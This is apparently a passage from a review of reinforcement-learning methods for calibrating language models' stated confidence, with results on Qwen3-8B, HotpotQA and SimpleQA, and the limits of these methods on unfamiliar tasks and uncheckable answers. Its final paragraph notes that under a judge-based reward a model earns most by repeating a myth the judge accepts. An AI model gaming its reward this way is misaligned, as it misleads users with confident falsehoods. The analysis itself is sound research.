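When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, and its AUROC on HotpotQA rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, a weaker result than their main model's.

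To widen the range, Wang and colleagues add a stage of training on examples before the rewards begin. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share that were right and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 10 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1. They use equal numbers of examples for every target and train the model's reasoning only on the right responses. Across 16 question sets, this improved calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods tested.

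*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that the problem comes from writing confidence as text, and that no change to the reward can fix it. It instead calculates a confidence score directly from the model, which allows more precise training. But Wang and colleagues achieved an improvement with ordinary written numbers, which suggests that the limit is at least less strict than the paper claims. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidence but also rewards the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

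### Unfamiliar tasks and answers nobody can check

Even with the combined reward, calibration can fail badly on an unfamiliar task. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA got 91% of a set of common-sense questions right, but its ECE was 0.30, so it must have been far too unsure. On SimpleQA it got 12% right with an ECE of 0.34, so it was far too sure. Its average confidence was roughly 61% on the first set and 46% on the second, so confidence differed by 15 points while accuracy differed by 79. The model also still gave high confidence to contradictory answers, and its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

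All of these methods also need a way to check whether each answer is right. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic marking could make training unstable. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, which isn't true of questions about which career to choose or how to interpret a poem.

For longer factual texts, Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether a judge considers the sentence true. The derivation still applies, but $q$ is now the chance that the judge will accept the sentence. If the judge accepts a common myth nine times out of ten, the model gets the most reward by repeating the myth with 90% confidence.
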